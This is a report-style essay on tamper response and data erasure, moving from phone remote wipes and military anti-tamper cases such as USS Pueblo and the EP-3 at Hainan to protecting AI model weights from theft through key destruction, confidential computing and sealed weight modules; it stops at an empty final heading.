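A device's acknowledgment of a remote wipe shows that the command arrived, but not that the erasure finished. According to Apple, when the command comes from iCloud or a management service, the device sends the acknowledgment and then performs the wipe. With Exchange, the device checks in with the server before wiping. The University of Tennessee Health Science Center tells staff that they cannot verify the results of a remote wipe. It classifies a remote wipe only as "clear", NIST's term for erasure that prevents data recovery through the device's ordinary interface. It classifies a full erase selected from the phone's own menu as "purge", the level meant to withstand laboratory recovery techniques, provided that encryption was on and covered all the data.

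Managed Lost Mode is a milder option than wiping that lets administrators lock a phone, display a number to call, request the phone's location and make it play a sound. Trio, which sells device management software, recommends locking a phone that might be recovered and wiping one that has been stolen or holds data too sensitive to leave on it. Some hardware security modules have similar graded responses, but with phones, a person chooses which one to use.

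### When the order never arrives

A remote wipe can complete only when the device is online, as Trio points out. If the device is switched off, has no signal or is shielded from radio, the command stays on the server and may never be delivered. The owner also has to notice the theft before sending the command. If a thief takes a laptop on Friday evening and the owner finds out on Monday morning, the thief has had it for more than two days and may have turned off its network connection in the first minute.

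The harm from a failed remote wipe depends on the state of the device when the thief took it. Meijer and van Gastel distinguish between a machine that is off and one that is running with its storage unlocked. If the machine is off and its encryption software is sound, the data stay confidential as long as the owner refuses to enter the password, so the owner loses little when the wipe command cannot reach it. Software encryption typically keeps the key in memory while the machine is on, so a thief with physical access to a running machine may be able to extract the key. A remote wipe is therefore most useful when the machine is running and unlocked, but a thief can block the wipe by isolating the machine without turning it off.

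A server that runs an AI model needs the weights in usable form to answer requests, so it keeps them that way nearly all the time. A remote wipe could erase them only if the command arrived before an intruder cut the connection.

Two other triggers don't need a link at the moment of the theft. An attempt limit erases the device after too many wrong passcodes, and Apple lets both users and administrators set one on an iPhone or iPad. Without a limit, someone who could try one passcode every second would get through all one million six-digit passcodes in under 12 days. If the device erased itself after ten wrong guesses, a thief guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000. The thief's real odds are better, because many people choose birthdays and simple patterns.

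The attempt limit works only if every guess has to go through the device that counts them. If a thief could copy the encrypted data and try passcodes on another computer, the count would never rise. On the drives where the password contributed nothing to the key, a thief could have skipped the guessing. The limit also does nothing against someone who watched the owner type the passcode. An attempt limit suits a phone, which a person unlocks many times a day, much better than a server that has to restart by itself after a power cut.

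A heartbeat trigger, which erases the keys if no renewal arrives by a deadline, covers some of these cases even if the thief isolates the device. However, the device needs a clock that the thief cannot turn back and enough power to act when the deadline passes. A device without a battery would have to check the time when someone next switched it on and, if the deadline had passed, erase its keys before doing anything else.

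The owner has to choose how long a device waits for a heartbeat before erasing its keys. A 24-hour deadline gives a thief at most a day to work on the device, but a two-day network failure would erase the keys on every device the owner has. With a 30-day deadline, ordinary failures would rarely matter, but the thief would have up to a month. The designer of a drone that may lose its radio link on a normal flight faces the same choice. A heartbeat makes most sense where the owner can easily restore the keys, or where the connection is so reliable that a long silence almost certainly means trouble.

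| Trigger | What sets it off | What the owner relies on | When it misses a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote wipe | A command from the owner or an administrator | Someone notices in time and the device is online | The device is off, out of range or isolated |
| Attempt limit | Too many wrong passcodes | The device counts every guess | The thief knows the passcode or takes the device while it is unlocked |
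| Heartbeat trigger | No renewal before the deadline | A trustworthy clock, power and a normally reliable link | The thief finishes before the deadline |

An owner can use all three on one device because they fail in different circumstances. Each one added also creates another way for the owner to lose data without any theft, so combining them makes the most sense when a good backup exists.

### Making a stolen phone harder to sell

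Erasing a stolen phone protects its data, but the thief can still sell the phone. Apple's Activation Lock discourages resale by tying the phone to its owner's account, so a stranger who erases it cannot set it up again without the owner's credentials. According to Trio, the lock stays on after the owner erases the phone through iCloud. After an employer's wipe, whether the lock stays on depends on how the company enrolled the phone.

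A lock like this can discourage theft only if thieves know about it beforehand and cannot earn enough by selling the phone for parts. It is a milder form of the disablement that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI chips. A locked phone is of little use to a buyer, as is a burnt-out chip, but an owner who recovers the phone can unlock it with a password.

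## Anti-tamper protection in munitions and military drones

A foreign army that recovers a missile or a crashed drone may want to take it apart to learn how to copy it or defend against it. The US Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (Directive 5200.47E, 2015) uses the term "anti-tamper" for engineering work meant to prevent or delay this, to keep an adversary from developing countermeasures, acquiring the technology or altering the weapon.

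Anti-tamper protection includes more than automatic erasure. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the examples of encrypting a weapon's software and covering its chips with a thin opaque coating that makes them hard to extract or dissect without great damage. A programme can use both on one chip. The military usually classifies the techniques it uses on a particular weapon, so the public record mostly covers who had to add protection, what it cost and what went wrong.

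GAO writes that these techniques can only delay or discourage exploitation, not prevent it. Delay is still useful because a weapon's advantage fades over time. If an enemy needs eight years to understand a captured sensor and the United States replaces the sensor after six, the capture does little harm. Stolen model weights also lose value as better models appear, so protection that lasts a few years could be worthwhile even if a determined state eventually defeats it.

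Protecting a missile is harder than protecting a bank's hardware security module, because a bank can replace the keys that were in a lost module, but an army that loses a missile cannot change the design of the thousands still in its depots. The enemy can learn that design from a single missile in which the protection failed.

An enemy also has many chances to obtain US weapons, which reach other countries through exports, theft, combat losses and accidents on routine missions. One programme office told GAO that it had lost an estimated 30 systems during military operations. An export customer owns the weapon lawfully and can study it in a laboratory for years, like the holder of an AI chip under an arms-control agreement. The customer may in turn worry that the seller has hidden an off switch inside.

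### Who decides what to protect

In 1999, the Department of Defense told the armed services to start using anti-tamper techniques. The program manager, who runs a weapon's development, identifies its critical technologies, assesses the threats to them and chooses the protection. The official who approves the weapon's move to its next stage must also approve the list of critical information and the anti-tamper plan, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*.

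The 2015 directive also assigns duties to other officials. The Secretary of the Air Force writes guidance for the whole Department of Defense and confirms that a weapon meets the requirements before export. Each service must arrange an evaluation by people outside the programme. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence and secures government communications, checks that the encryption is as strong as the rest of the protection.

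Under the directive, the services set requirements according to how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be. A radar that never leaves a guarded base might therefore need less protection than the same radar on an aircraft patrolling a hostile coast.

Program managers have struggled with the first step, deciding which technologies are critical. The department's handbook defined a technology as critical if its compromise would degrade combat effectiveness, shorten the weapon's expected combat life or significantly change the program's direction. One manager used this definition to list 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another treated an entire system as a single critical technology, and the agency divided it into about 15.

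Some managers made the opposite mistake. The policy also covered unclassified technologies, but the manager of the programme that had lost about 30 systems told GAO that it needed no protection because none of its critical technologies were classified. The department had reported that others were trying to reverse engineer the programme's technology.

The definitions still differed four years later. *Defense Acquisitions* (GAO, 2008) reported that the Army counted only state-of-the-art technologies as critical program information, while the Navy used that term for software and put hardware under "critical technologies". Two programmes could therefore use the same component and protect it differently. An enemy who captured the unprotected version might learn enough to defeat both. In 2004, an intelligence official had described a case in which only one of two services at first protected a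 technology they shared, though both eventually did.

Managers also lacked good information about the threat. Some received contradictory assessments of how well foreign countries could reverse engineer a weapon. Underestimating that ability exposes the technology, and overestimating it means the programme pays for protection it doesn't need. Four of the five programmes with experience of choosing protection told GAO they had difficulty judging how much was enough.

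GAO asked the Department of Defense for formal department-wide direction. The department disagreed, saying it was already updating a related directive. In 2015 it issued both the anti-tamper directive and an instruction on critical information, which required equivalent protection for the same information across programmes (Department of Defense, 2015).

### The price of adding protection late

Most programmes had no separate budget for anti-tamper work, so it competed with everything else the manager had promised to deliver. GAO collected these examples for its 2004 review:

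| Programme | Cost of protection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade of an existing system | An estimated $31 million, or 10% of total unit cost | The largest buyer might not afford the planned number |
| Programme with an inadequate budget | An estimated $56 million, a 10% budget increase | The manager waited for separate funding before starting |
| Programme with a modified contract | $12.5 million, after the contractor first estimated $35 million | Contributed to a six-month delay |
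| System that might be exported | An estimated $87 million for two technologies, about half of it for testing | Work might take five years, and would begin only if the export was approved |
| International programme | No estimate yet | A 60-day delay while waiting for the estimate |

Anti-tamper techniques sometimes damaged the weapons they were supposed to protect. In one programme, the team applying a protective coating did not coordinate with the teams working on other parts, and nobody discovered problems until just before production. The coating made the system malfunction, so the programme needed a waiver to test the system without it. Another programme tried a general-purpose coating, which also caused malfunctions. It asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor then developed a new coating and other methods that worked.

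A third programme needed protection for miniaturised parts, but the technique, due in 2002, was delayed to 2006. Until then, US personnel would guard the system in foreign countries and keep it in a locked room. Defence officials told GAO that physical security can be less reliable than protection built into the equipment.

These cases suggest that tamper response would be harder to add to AI accelerators once the server has been designed around them. A mesh or coating affects cooling, repairs and electrical behaviour, so a designer who adds it late may have to change parts that already worked. The 10% figures are a poor guide to the cost because they come from two very different programmes, and GAO looked closely at only six programmes, chosen partly for their experience with the policy.

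Outsiders can learn something about what anti-tamper protection costs, but almost nothing about how long it holds up in a capable laboratory. In 2008, GAO did not assess whether programmes had installed enough of it. A GAO page archived in December 2020 still listed anti-tamper among the programmes that should establish measures of how effective and timely their processes were.

### USS Pueblo

A coating protects equipment after its owner has lost it. Crews operating secret equipment have also had orders to destroy it before capture. Two emergencies show why their commanders later wanted a more automatic method of destruction.

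North Korea seized USS Pueblo, a small US Navy ship that intercepted radio and radar signals, near the port of Wonsan on 23 January 1968. The ship had no system for rapid destruction, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Pueblo Scapegoat*. Its crew had fire axes, sledgehammers, two slow paper shredders and a small incinerator.

NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment* reconstructs what happened from interviews with the crew after their release. The crew received an order to prepare for destruction fairly early but didn't carry it out until the North Koreans opened fire, which left them between 20 and 40 minutes. They burned documents in two or three trash cans in a passageway and tore up others. They packed more into weighted bags to throw overboard, and used laundry bags and mattress covers when those ran out, but only one bag went into the sea.

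The NSA estimated that North Korea obtained 50% to 80% of the classified documents. The range is wide because nobody knew how many torn pages the North Koreans could piece together.

The crew did even worse with the interception equipment, destroying only about 5% of it beyond repair. Eleven men worked at various times in a small space with too few tools. They smashed the front panels but did little damage to the parts inside. The damaged panels then locked the equipment into its racks, so the crew could not pull it out to destroy those parts.

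Hammering the encryption machines more effectively would probably not have helped much. North Korea also captured spare parts and maintenance manuals, and interrogated the crew for eleven months. NSA estimated that the technicians' explanations saved three to six months of work on the machines, although the North Koreans could eventually have learned this from the hardware and manuals. Even a perfect tamper response in the machines would not have removed these other sources.

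The ship was also carrying four encryption machines without the keys to operate them, and old keys from November and December 1967, none of which it had any use for. The Navy had sent the ship a list authorising the destruction of the old keys, but the post office returned it undelivered. Navy rules required the crew to destroy old keys by the middle of the following month even if no list arrived. Because the crew could not identify which keys they had destroyed during the attack, NSA had to assume that all of them might have been captured.

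A Navy court of inquiry blamed people more than equipment. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the court recommended courts-martial for the ship's captain and the head of the intelligence detachment, with proposed charges that included failing to train their men in emergency destruction. NSA also criticised the lack of planning, but added that the destruction devices did not suit the size and complexity of what the crew had to destroy.

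### The EP-3 at Hainan

A US Navy crew faced a similar emergency on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with their EP-3E surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The damaged EP-3E fell thousands of feet before its pilot regained control and landed at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan.

A team from the NSA and the armed services investigated what China had gained. Its report became public in 2017 among documents leaked by Edward Snowden (The Intercept, *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China*, 2017). The EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team (2001) reported in *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment* that the aircraft landed 29 minutes after the collision and the crew left it about 26 minutes later. The team concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive.

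They did not, partly because the plan kept changing. The mission commander told the crew to prepare to bail out, then to prepare to ditch in the sea and start destroying material, and then he decided to land. Under squadron instructions, classified material should go down with the aircraft if it was going to ditch in more than 6,000 feet of water, but the crew should destroy everything if it was going to land in hostile territory. The crew could not choose the right response without knowing which would happen.

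Many of the crew didn't know that the aircraft was going to land. Nobody announced the decision, and the cabin was so noisy that people could barely understand announcements through their helmets. Some realised only when they saw land or heard the landing gear. The officer in charge of communications intelligence assumed that the aircraft would ditch and kept the material on board. One laptop with sensitive signal-analysis software went into the galley undamaged.

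The crew had a blunt hatchet about 16 inches long, meant for cutting a way out of the aircraft, and no shredder. They attacked the displays and controls they could reach, but the more important components were rugged and harder to get at. Someone threw a portable computer to the floor without damaging its drive. Others used the metal box that held cryptographic keys as a hammer until it burst open and scattered the keys, which the crew lost time gathering. Somebody also took the pilots' emergency checklists, and the crew destroyed them with the secret papers while the pilots were trying to fly the crippled aircraft.

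When China returned the aircraft in pieces, the drives in two of the most sensitive computers were shattered. The team repeated in a laboratory what the crew had done to one of the drives, and it caused no damage. The team concluded that Chinese specialists had probably copied both drives and then broken them, so the owner could infer very little from a broken drive about whether anyone had read it.

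Only one of the 24 people on board recalled taking part in an in-flight destruction drill. Fifteen had received some instruction without drills, and eight had received none. The assessment team said the crew had performed poorly overall in protecting classified material, but also blamed the "systemic complacency" of the organisations that had prepared them. A separate official report, covered by CBS News, found no fault with the crew's performance, though its investigators too recommended regular destruction drills.

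The team rated the damage to tactical signals intelligence against China as medium and the damage to the wider effort as low. A medium rating meant that the United States could recover with concerted effort. Both ratings assumed that China would fully exploit everything it captured. By July 2001, the team had seen no resulting change in Chinese communications. The historian Jeffrey Richelson told The Intercept that the incident may not have caused huge intelligence losses.

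### Equipment designed to be captured

The encryption equipment on both vessels did much better than the intelligence equipment beside it. NSA designed its encryption machines assuming that an enemy would sometimes capture one. According to NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, the agency's director told Congress after the Pueblo's loss that a message's security depended on a key that changed at least every 24 hours, so someone with the machine but no key could not read the message.

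This approach let the Navy respond usefully after the capture. The day after North Korea seized the Pueblo, US forces received orders to stop using the current keys for the main systems. NSA judged that the captured machines posed between zero and minimal threat to US communications.

On the EP-3, the crew threw out an estimated 95% of the keys and codebooks. They zeroized the 16 encryption devices that remained, and the assessment team considered this completely effective. The crew had failed to break a hard drive with an axe, but they could erase the keys because the devices had a built-in function for it. US authorities replaced all but one of the keys left on board within 15 hours. The last, a worldwide GPS key with 250,000 users, took until 12 April to replace.

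Replacing a key protects only future messages. If a foreign power had recorded messages while a captured key was in use, it could decrypt them later. The old keys on the Pueblo put two more months of traffic at risk, which is why the agency regretted losing them so much.

The Pueblo damage assessment also wrongly assumed that the keys were secret. Mobley (2015), in *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo*, points out that a spy ring run by John Walker had been supplying keys to the Soviet Union since 1967, which the assessors did not know. If the Soviet Union obtained the captured machines, it could have used them with Walker's keys, because a design that relies on the key staying secret does not protect against an insider who sells it.

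The EP-3 assessment team wanted to extend the same approach to intelligence equipment. It thought designers should assume that a computer would be captured, rather than rely on the crew to destroy it in time, and use encryption or rapid overwriting to make its contents useless. The team thought that a recorder with built-in encryption would probably have prevented the loss of one tape of intercepted communications, but it found no universal solution because the equipment varied so much. It also recommended carrying less sensitive material. The aircraft had nearly a month of keys that would not take effect until long after its scheduled landing, and one laptop contained the source code of its analysis software, which the mission did not require.

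Only part of this approach applies to AI weights, because a developer cannot replace stolen weights the way the Navy replaced its keys. Like the intelligence software on the EP-3, weights keep working for anyone who has a readable copy.

### When nobody is on board

A drone has no crew to smash equipment or throw it overboard, so either its remote operator or the drone itself has to start the destruction. Zeroization suits drones well because it is quick and needs no tools.

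The difficult part is deciding when to erase. A drone about to be captured may already have lost the radio link that would carry the order. A heartbeat trigger, which erases the keys when a regular signal stops arriving, could also erase them when the drone has only flown behind a mountain. If those keys also protect the drone's communications, the operator may then be unable to reach it or guide it home when the signal returns.

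The EP-3 crew had a similar problem. They needed their encrypted satellite radio to report the emergency and their landing, and the assessment team recommended identifying communications equipment that a crew should zeroize or destroy only once they no longer needed it. A drone's designer could likewise separate the keys for stored data from those for communications and erase the stored-data keys earlier. The drone has to keep any keys it needs for its response to a lost link until that response is complete.

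An enemy who recovers an intact drone can study its shape, engine, sensors and circuit boards even if its keys have been erased. An explosive charge could destroy some of these parts, but ground crews would have to handle it before every flight, and a fault could injure them or bring down a working aircraft. The charge and its safety mechanisms also need costly testing and add weight that could go to fuel or sensors. For a cheap drone that an army expects to lose in large numbers, the charge may cost more than the secrets are worth. If the charge fails to go off in a crash, whoever recovers the drone can study its design and also has a live explosive.

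A drone can also reveal information through its transmissions without being captured, and destroying it after a crash cannot protect what it has already sent. One of the computers left on the EP-3 could process data-link signals from two US drones, the Hunter and the Predator. The assessment team rated the loss of that capability as low because the signals were unclassified and the drones broadcast them without encryption.

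An explosive munition already carries a charge, so adding a self-destruct function is less of a burden, but the function has to work almost every time. Suppose an army fires 10,000 small munitions designed to self-destruct if they don't explode on impact, and 500 don't explode. If the self-destruct function fails 1% of the time, about five intact munitions remain. If it fails 10% of the time, about 50 remain. The difference is very important to people who live nearby but matters much less to an enemy laboratory, because even five samples are plenty to study. A test-range failure rate is also only a starting point, since munitions used in war may be older, or land on softer ground, than the ones the manufacturer tested.

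Drones that run an AI model on board combine these problems. An opponent can recover the model's weights from the wreckage, and every drone of the same type may carry the same copy. A drone brought down with its power on may, like a running server, still have the weights in memory in usable form. If even one drone in a thousand fails to erase its copy, an army that loses thousands of them should expect the weights to leak. The EP-3 team's advice to carry only what the mission needs applies here too. A drone that only has to recognise vehicles can carry a small model trained for that task instead of the developer's most capable model.

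## Denying a thief the use of model weights

A drone carries one copy of its model's weights, but a company that trains and sells a leading AI model has many, some of them on other companies' machines. Because a thief needs only one copy, the company has to know where they all are before it can plan to destroy them.

### Where the copies are

Copies of the weights start to accumulate during training, when the software saves them at intervals as checkpoints so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, describes these checkpoints as representing months of computing. An early checkpoint may be worth little to a thief, but a late one is close to the finished model.

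After training, developers usually store the weights in readable form until someone encrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design guide for running models on machines whose owner shouldn't be able to see the weights. For the most sensitive models, it suggests destroying the readable copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready, because the readable copy would be easier to steal.

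The encrypted copy goes into storage wherever the model will run. A server there decrypts the weights and keeps them in its accelerators' memory while it answers requests. During training, the weights keep changing and stay on tightly controlled machines. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that once a model is in service, its weights are fixed and are often held on another company's accelerators. A popular model runs on many groups of accelerators, each holding a full copy of the weights.

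Developers also use several suppliers at once. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that one developer trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and that the weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre they run in. Some customers want the model on their own premises, which puts a copy in a building that the developer doesn't guard.

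Other copies of the weights exist for convenience. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become rarer. A thief can target these copies instead of the well-protected ones. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to bypass the main security system.

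| Location | Usual state of the weights | Effect of destroying the key |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for a model in service | Encrypted | The copy becomes unreadable |
| Accelerator memory during use | Readable | None |
| Checkpoints and newly finished weights | Often readable | None on a readable file |
| Backups | Either | The copy becomes unreadable only if it depends on that key |
| Partners' clouds and customers' premises | Encrypted in storage, readable in use | The stored copy becomes unreadable if nobody there has another copy of the key |
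| Researchers' computers | Either | None on a readable file |

### 200 seconds or 32 bytes

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. A model with one trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, fills a 1,000-gigabyte file. Overwriting that file at five gigabytes a second takes 200 seconds. If each parameter takes up two bytes, as is also common, the time doubles. The key that protects the 1,000-gigabyte file is 32 bytes, about 31 billion times smaller.

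A developer can shorten the 200-second overwrite by spreading the file over many drives. With 20 drives, each holds 50 gigabytes, and all of them could finish in ten seconds if they started together. However, every drive would have to stay powered and carry out the command correctly, and flash memory can retain old data after an overwrite. Overwriting 40 copies one after another, at 200 seconds each, would take more than two hours.

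If a single key protected all 40 copies, destroying it would make them all unreadable at once, but one false alarm could take the whole service offline. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies because a thief who obtained the key could read them all. They add that weights are so large that a developer might exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt with one key. A separate key for each site solves both problems and limits the damage from a false alarm to the site where it happened.

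The key can be kept off the server that stores the encrypted weights. In the guide's reference design, a separate key management service holds it. When the server starts, a protected program on it sends the service a signed proof of which code is running. The service checks the proof and returns the key in a form that only that program can decrypt. A thief who steals a server that is switched off therefore gets the encrypted weights but not the key. If the developer learns of the theft, it can set the service to refuse that server's requests, and can undo this if the alarm turns out to be false.

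This arrangement moves much of the risk to the key service. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account might be able to change the rules for releasing keys, and a cloud company that runs the service has physical access to it. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights, which would prevent an intruder from requesting keys at any other time.

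RAND's two highest security levels are stricter and require the protected environment to generate the encryption key and keep it inside. Some current environments have no permanent storage of their own, so the key might exist only in the memory of a program that has to keep running. A power cut would then destroy the key, just as a tamper response would, and the developer would need another way to restore the service.

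### What destroying the key leaves behind

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider methods for calculating with encrypted numbers too immature for models of this size, so a running model's weights stay readable in the accelerators' memory. Destroying the decryption key doesn't change what is already in memory, and the server can keep running without it.

A tamper response for a working server therefore has to clear the memory as well. If eight accelerators share the 1,000 gigabytes equally, each holds 125 and could overwrite its share in about 0.06 seconds, assuming a speed of two terabytes a second. But an accelerator can do this only while it has power and responds to commands, whereas the erasure circuit in a hardware security module needs only a small battery. Cutting the power also clears this kind of memory, though the contents can linger briefly.

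Once a readable copy of the weights has left the developer's site, no response at the site can affect it. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an intruder with access could send weight files out through the data centre's main network, the separate network administrators use to manage the machines, or a covert channel.

A thief who took only the encrypted file still needs the key, so destroying the key helps even after the theft. The developer can encrypt its own copy with a new key and then destroy every copy of the old one, without losing access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may store an encrypted file for years in the hope that the key leaks or that someone breaks the encryption. Destroying the old key rules out a later leak, but the thief could still wait for a breakthrough in code-breaking or computing.

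### Confidential computing and physical attack

Cloud companies already sell confidential computing, which partly solves the problem of readable weights. It runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, so a developer can use someone else's data centre without trusting the operator's administrators or software. Microsoft and OpenAI are working on such systems for running models, as are Amazon and Anthropic. The experts who ranked priorities for Gekker and colleagues put confidential computing fourth in importance.

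Confidential computing's main omission is physical attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial threat models, the lists of attackers that a product should withstand, exclude it. The paper also points out that on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor, so the accelerator cannot enforce them alone. Buyers shouldn't expect a server advertised as offering "confidential computing" to erase anything when someone opens it.

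The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to protect data well enough that an attack on a running program is no longer "economically or logically viable". NIST has a similar aim for hardware security modules. Defenses designed with this aim offer the least protection against a government that will pay almost any price.

*CloakLM* proposes breaking up and shuffling the weights in an accelerator's memory, so that a raw copy would be hard to reassemble into a model. Confidential computing protects data while they move between components, but it doesn't make weights already in the accelerator's memory less useful to someone who manages to read them. Shuffling the weights destroys nothing, so it carries no risk of a false trigger, but it relies on keeping the arrangement secret from whoever took the copy.

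### Tamper protection in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI developers, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The group wants developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch on the protections within six months of deciding to. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker comparable to a team of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

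The draft adds guidance to NIST's catalogue of security controls. Control SR-9 requires an organisation to have a tamper protection programme. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to the accelerators inside "Weight Enclaves", the isolated parts of a network where machines can access the most sensitive weights directly. The protection must cover every place where confidential data are in readable form. Protecting only the small part of the chip that stores its identity and keys would not be enough, because the computing cores and memory hold the weights.

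The draft is much less firm about what should happen after detection. Its guidance is that "response mechanisms may include zeroization of sensitive data", and each organisation chooses the mechanism based on its threat model and risk assessment. A developer could decide that a certain sensor should only stop the machine and call a guard. This flexibility makes sense in a first draft, since nobody yet has long experience with erasing accelerators automatically. But two developers could both follow SR-9 and give a thief very different amounts of time with readable weights.

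Chip companies would also have to use anti-tamper techniques during design and manufacture, because a hidden change at that stage could bypass every later protection. Developers would inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. They would also test a sample of new accelerators to confirm that the memory isolation works and that the chips produce valid proofs of their state and reject unauthorised code. The listed tests don't include setting off the tamper response, which would be the most direct evidence that it works but could destroy an expensive chip each time.

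The draft also limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, using hardware that intruders cannot reconfigure through software. With a limit of one megabyte a second, an intruder who used the entire connection unnoticed would need more than 11 days to copy 1,000 gigabytes. At a tenth of that rate, it would take almost four months. The limit addresses remote theft that a tamper sensor misses, before there is a copy beyond the developer's reach. It works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which the developer would need to guard like the weights.

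Developers cannot add most of this protection to accelerators they already own. Thiergart and colleagues tell them to approach chip companies while a new chip is still being designed, since security features take years to develop. GAO's reviews of American weapons found that adding protection late was expensive.

### A sealed module for weights

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module. It would store a model's weights and do all calculations with them inside one tamper-resistant boundary. A user could send a request and receive an answer, but no command would release the weights. A hardware security module (HSM) protects a key in the same way.

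More than 20 experts ranked the secure weight module eighth in importance. The ranking reflects their judgment and doesn't show that anyone can build the device. Several people who helped produce the agenda work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI developers. The agenda discloses that some of its recommendations could increase demand for those services, and RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper with this in mind.

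The main argument for the module is its simplicity. Even the best trusted execution environments depend on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, so an intruder would have fewer potential flaws to exploit. Its memory would store the weights separately from requests and answers, and an independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip performed an operation that wasn't permitted. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that certain leaks cannot happen in a device this simple, which is probably impossible for an ordinary GPU.

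The whole module is probably several years from production because its enclosure has to hold something close to a full GPU, while an HSM needs only a relatively simple chip. FIPS 140-3 gives designers a starting point for the enclosure, but Gekker and colleagues note that its drafters did not explicitly include state attackers in its scope. Gekker and colleagues want a stricter specification that combines intrusion detection and zeroization with defences against people who measure a device's power use or electromagnetic signals. Leading firms have estimated that developing tamper resistance against such attackers would take 18 months to four years.

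Developers will use the specialised accelerator only if it is fast enough. The agenda suggests a target of less than 10% loss of performance. At a 10% loss, a company with 10,000 accelerators would need about 1,100 more to do the same work. Gekker and colleagues expect the accelerator's design to be a bigger obstacle than the security measures, since chip companies have spent many years making ordinary GPUs fast.

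The US government may already have some of the necessary knowledge. Nevo, who is also a senior author of the agenda, points out that the government has held back some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. He proposes public funding to bring such technology into standard hardware design, and dedicated sites where specialists can try to break into AI hardware.

### The leak through the answers

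Even a perfect enclosure has to let the model's answers out. Someone who collects enough of them can train another model to imitate the first, a method called distillation, and the copy might work about as well. No sensor would detect this, because the module would be operating normally. Gekker and colleagues call distillation an open problem for many uses of AI and think it must be solved to get the full benefit of the module.

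An HSM has no comparable weakness if its commands are sound. Over decades, cryptographers have established which operations reveal practically nothing about a key, however often someone repeats them. No equivalent theory exists for AI models. A model's answers are useful because they contain some of what the model learned, so a designer cannot simply make them uninformative.

Gekker and colleagues suggest several partial measures. The module could return only the most likely words, without detailed probabilities, and withhold the model's intermediate reasoning. It could add a carefully chosen amount of random noise to its answers. The operator could also watch for patterns of requests that suggest someone is copying the model. Some of these measures would also hurt honest customers. For example, a scientist might need the detailed probabilities, and a company thoroughly testing its own product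 could send requests that look like a thief's.

The SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data doesn't solve this problem, because answers have to leave fast enough to be useful. The limit does help if the developer serves very few people, because an internal model that writes short research plans for a small team gives someone trying to imitate it much less material than a public chatbot does.

### A secure building, and servers already in use

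A developer that cannot wait for a sealed module can build more of the protection into the facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for facilities that run finished models at Security Level 5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The rules for communication between the parts are simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically.

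RAND concludes that developers could build such centres today with proven technologies. They would be inconvenient to use because they have few connections to the outside, their software rarely changes and hardly anyone may enter. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they are unsuitable for general use. A company that updates its chatbot every week and serves millions of people would find it hard to work this way.

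A strong building also gives a tamper response more time. If walls and guards delay an armed group for ten minutes after the alarm, a server can overwrite the 1,000 gigabytes three times. If an intruder is already at the rack when the alarm sounds, even one pass takes too long. A ten-minute delay also allows a person to confirm the attack before anything irreversible happens, if they are somewhere safe and the connection still works. An insider with permission to be in the room gives no advance warning.

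Apple already runs AI servers with tamper detection in their cases. The servers, described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, run larger models in the company's data centres to handle some requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs. During manufacture, Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, with an outside observer present, and Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys. Customers' devices send data only to servers with a valid certificate.

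These servers also perform cryptographic erasure routinely. Each time one restarts, its security chip creates new random keys for the data volume and never saves them, so anything an earlier session wrote there becomes unreadable. Apple can do this at every restart because nothing on that volume needs to survive, and an accidental erasure would lose at most the requests in progress.

Apple designed this system to protect users' requests, and only part of the design carries over to weights. Apple assumes that a very skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server while it is running. It therefore makes attacks on many servers expensive and easy to notice, and ensures that any single server can decrypt only a small portion of the requests. A thief who breaks into one server might read some people's requests but couldn't choose whose. Spreading data across servers in this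 way doesn't protect weights, because every group of accelerators that runs a model holds all of it. A developer could copy the sealed cases, the inspections and the practice of never saving keys, but would still need a tamper response that clears readable weights from memory.

### Weights that resist retraining

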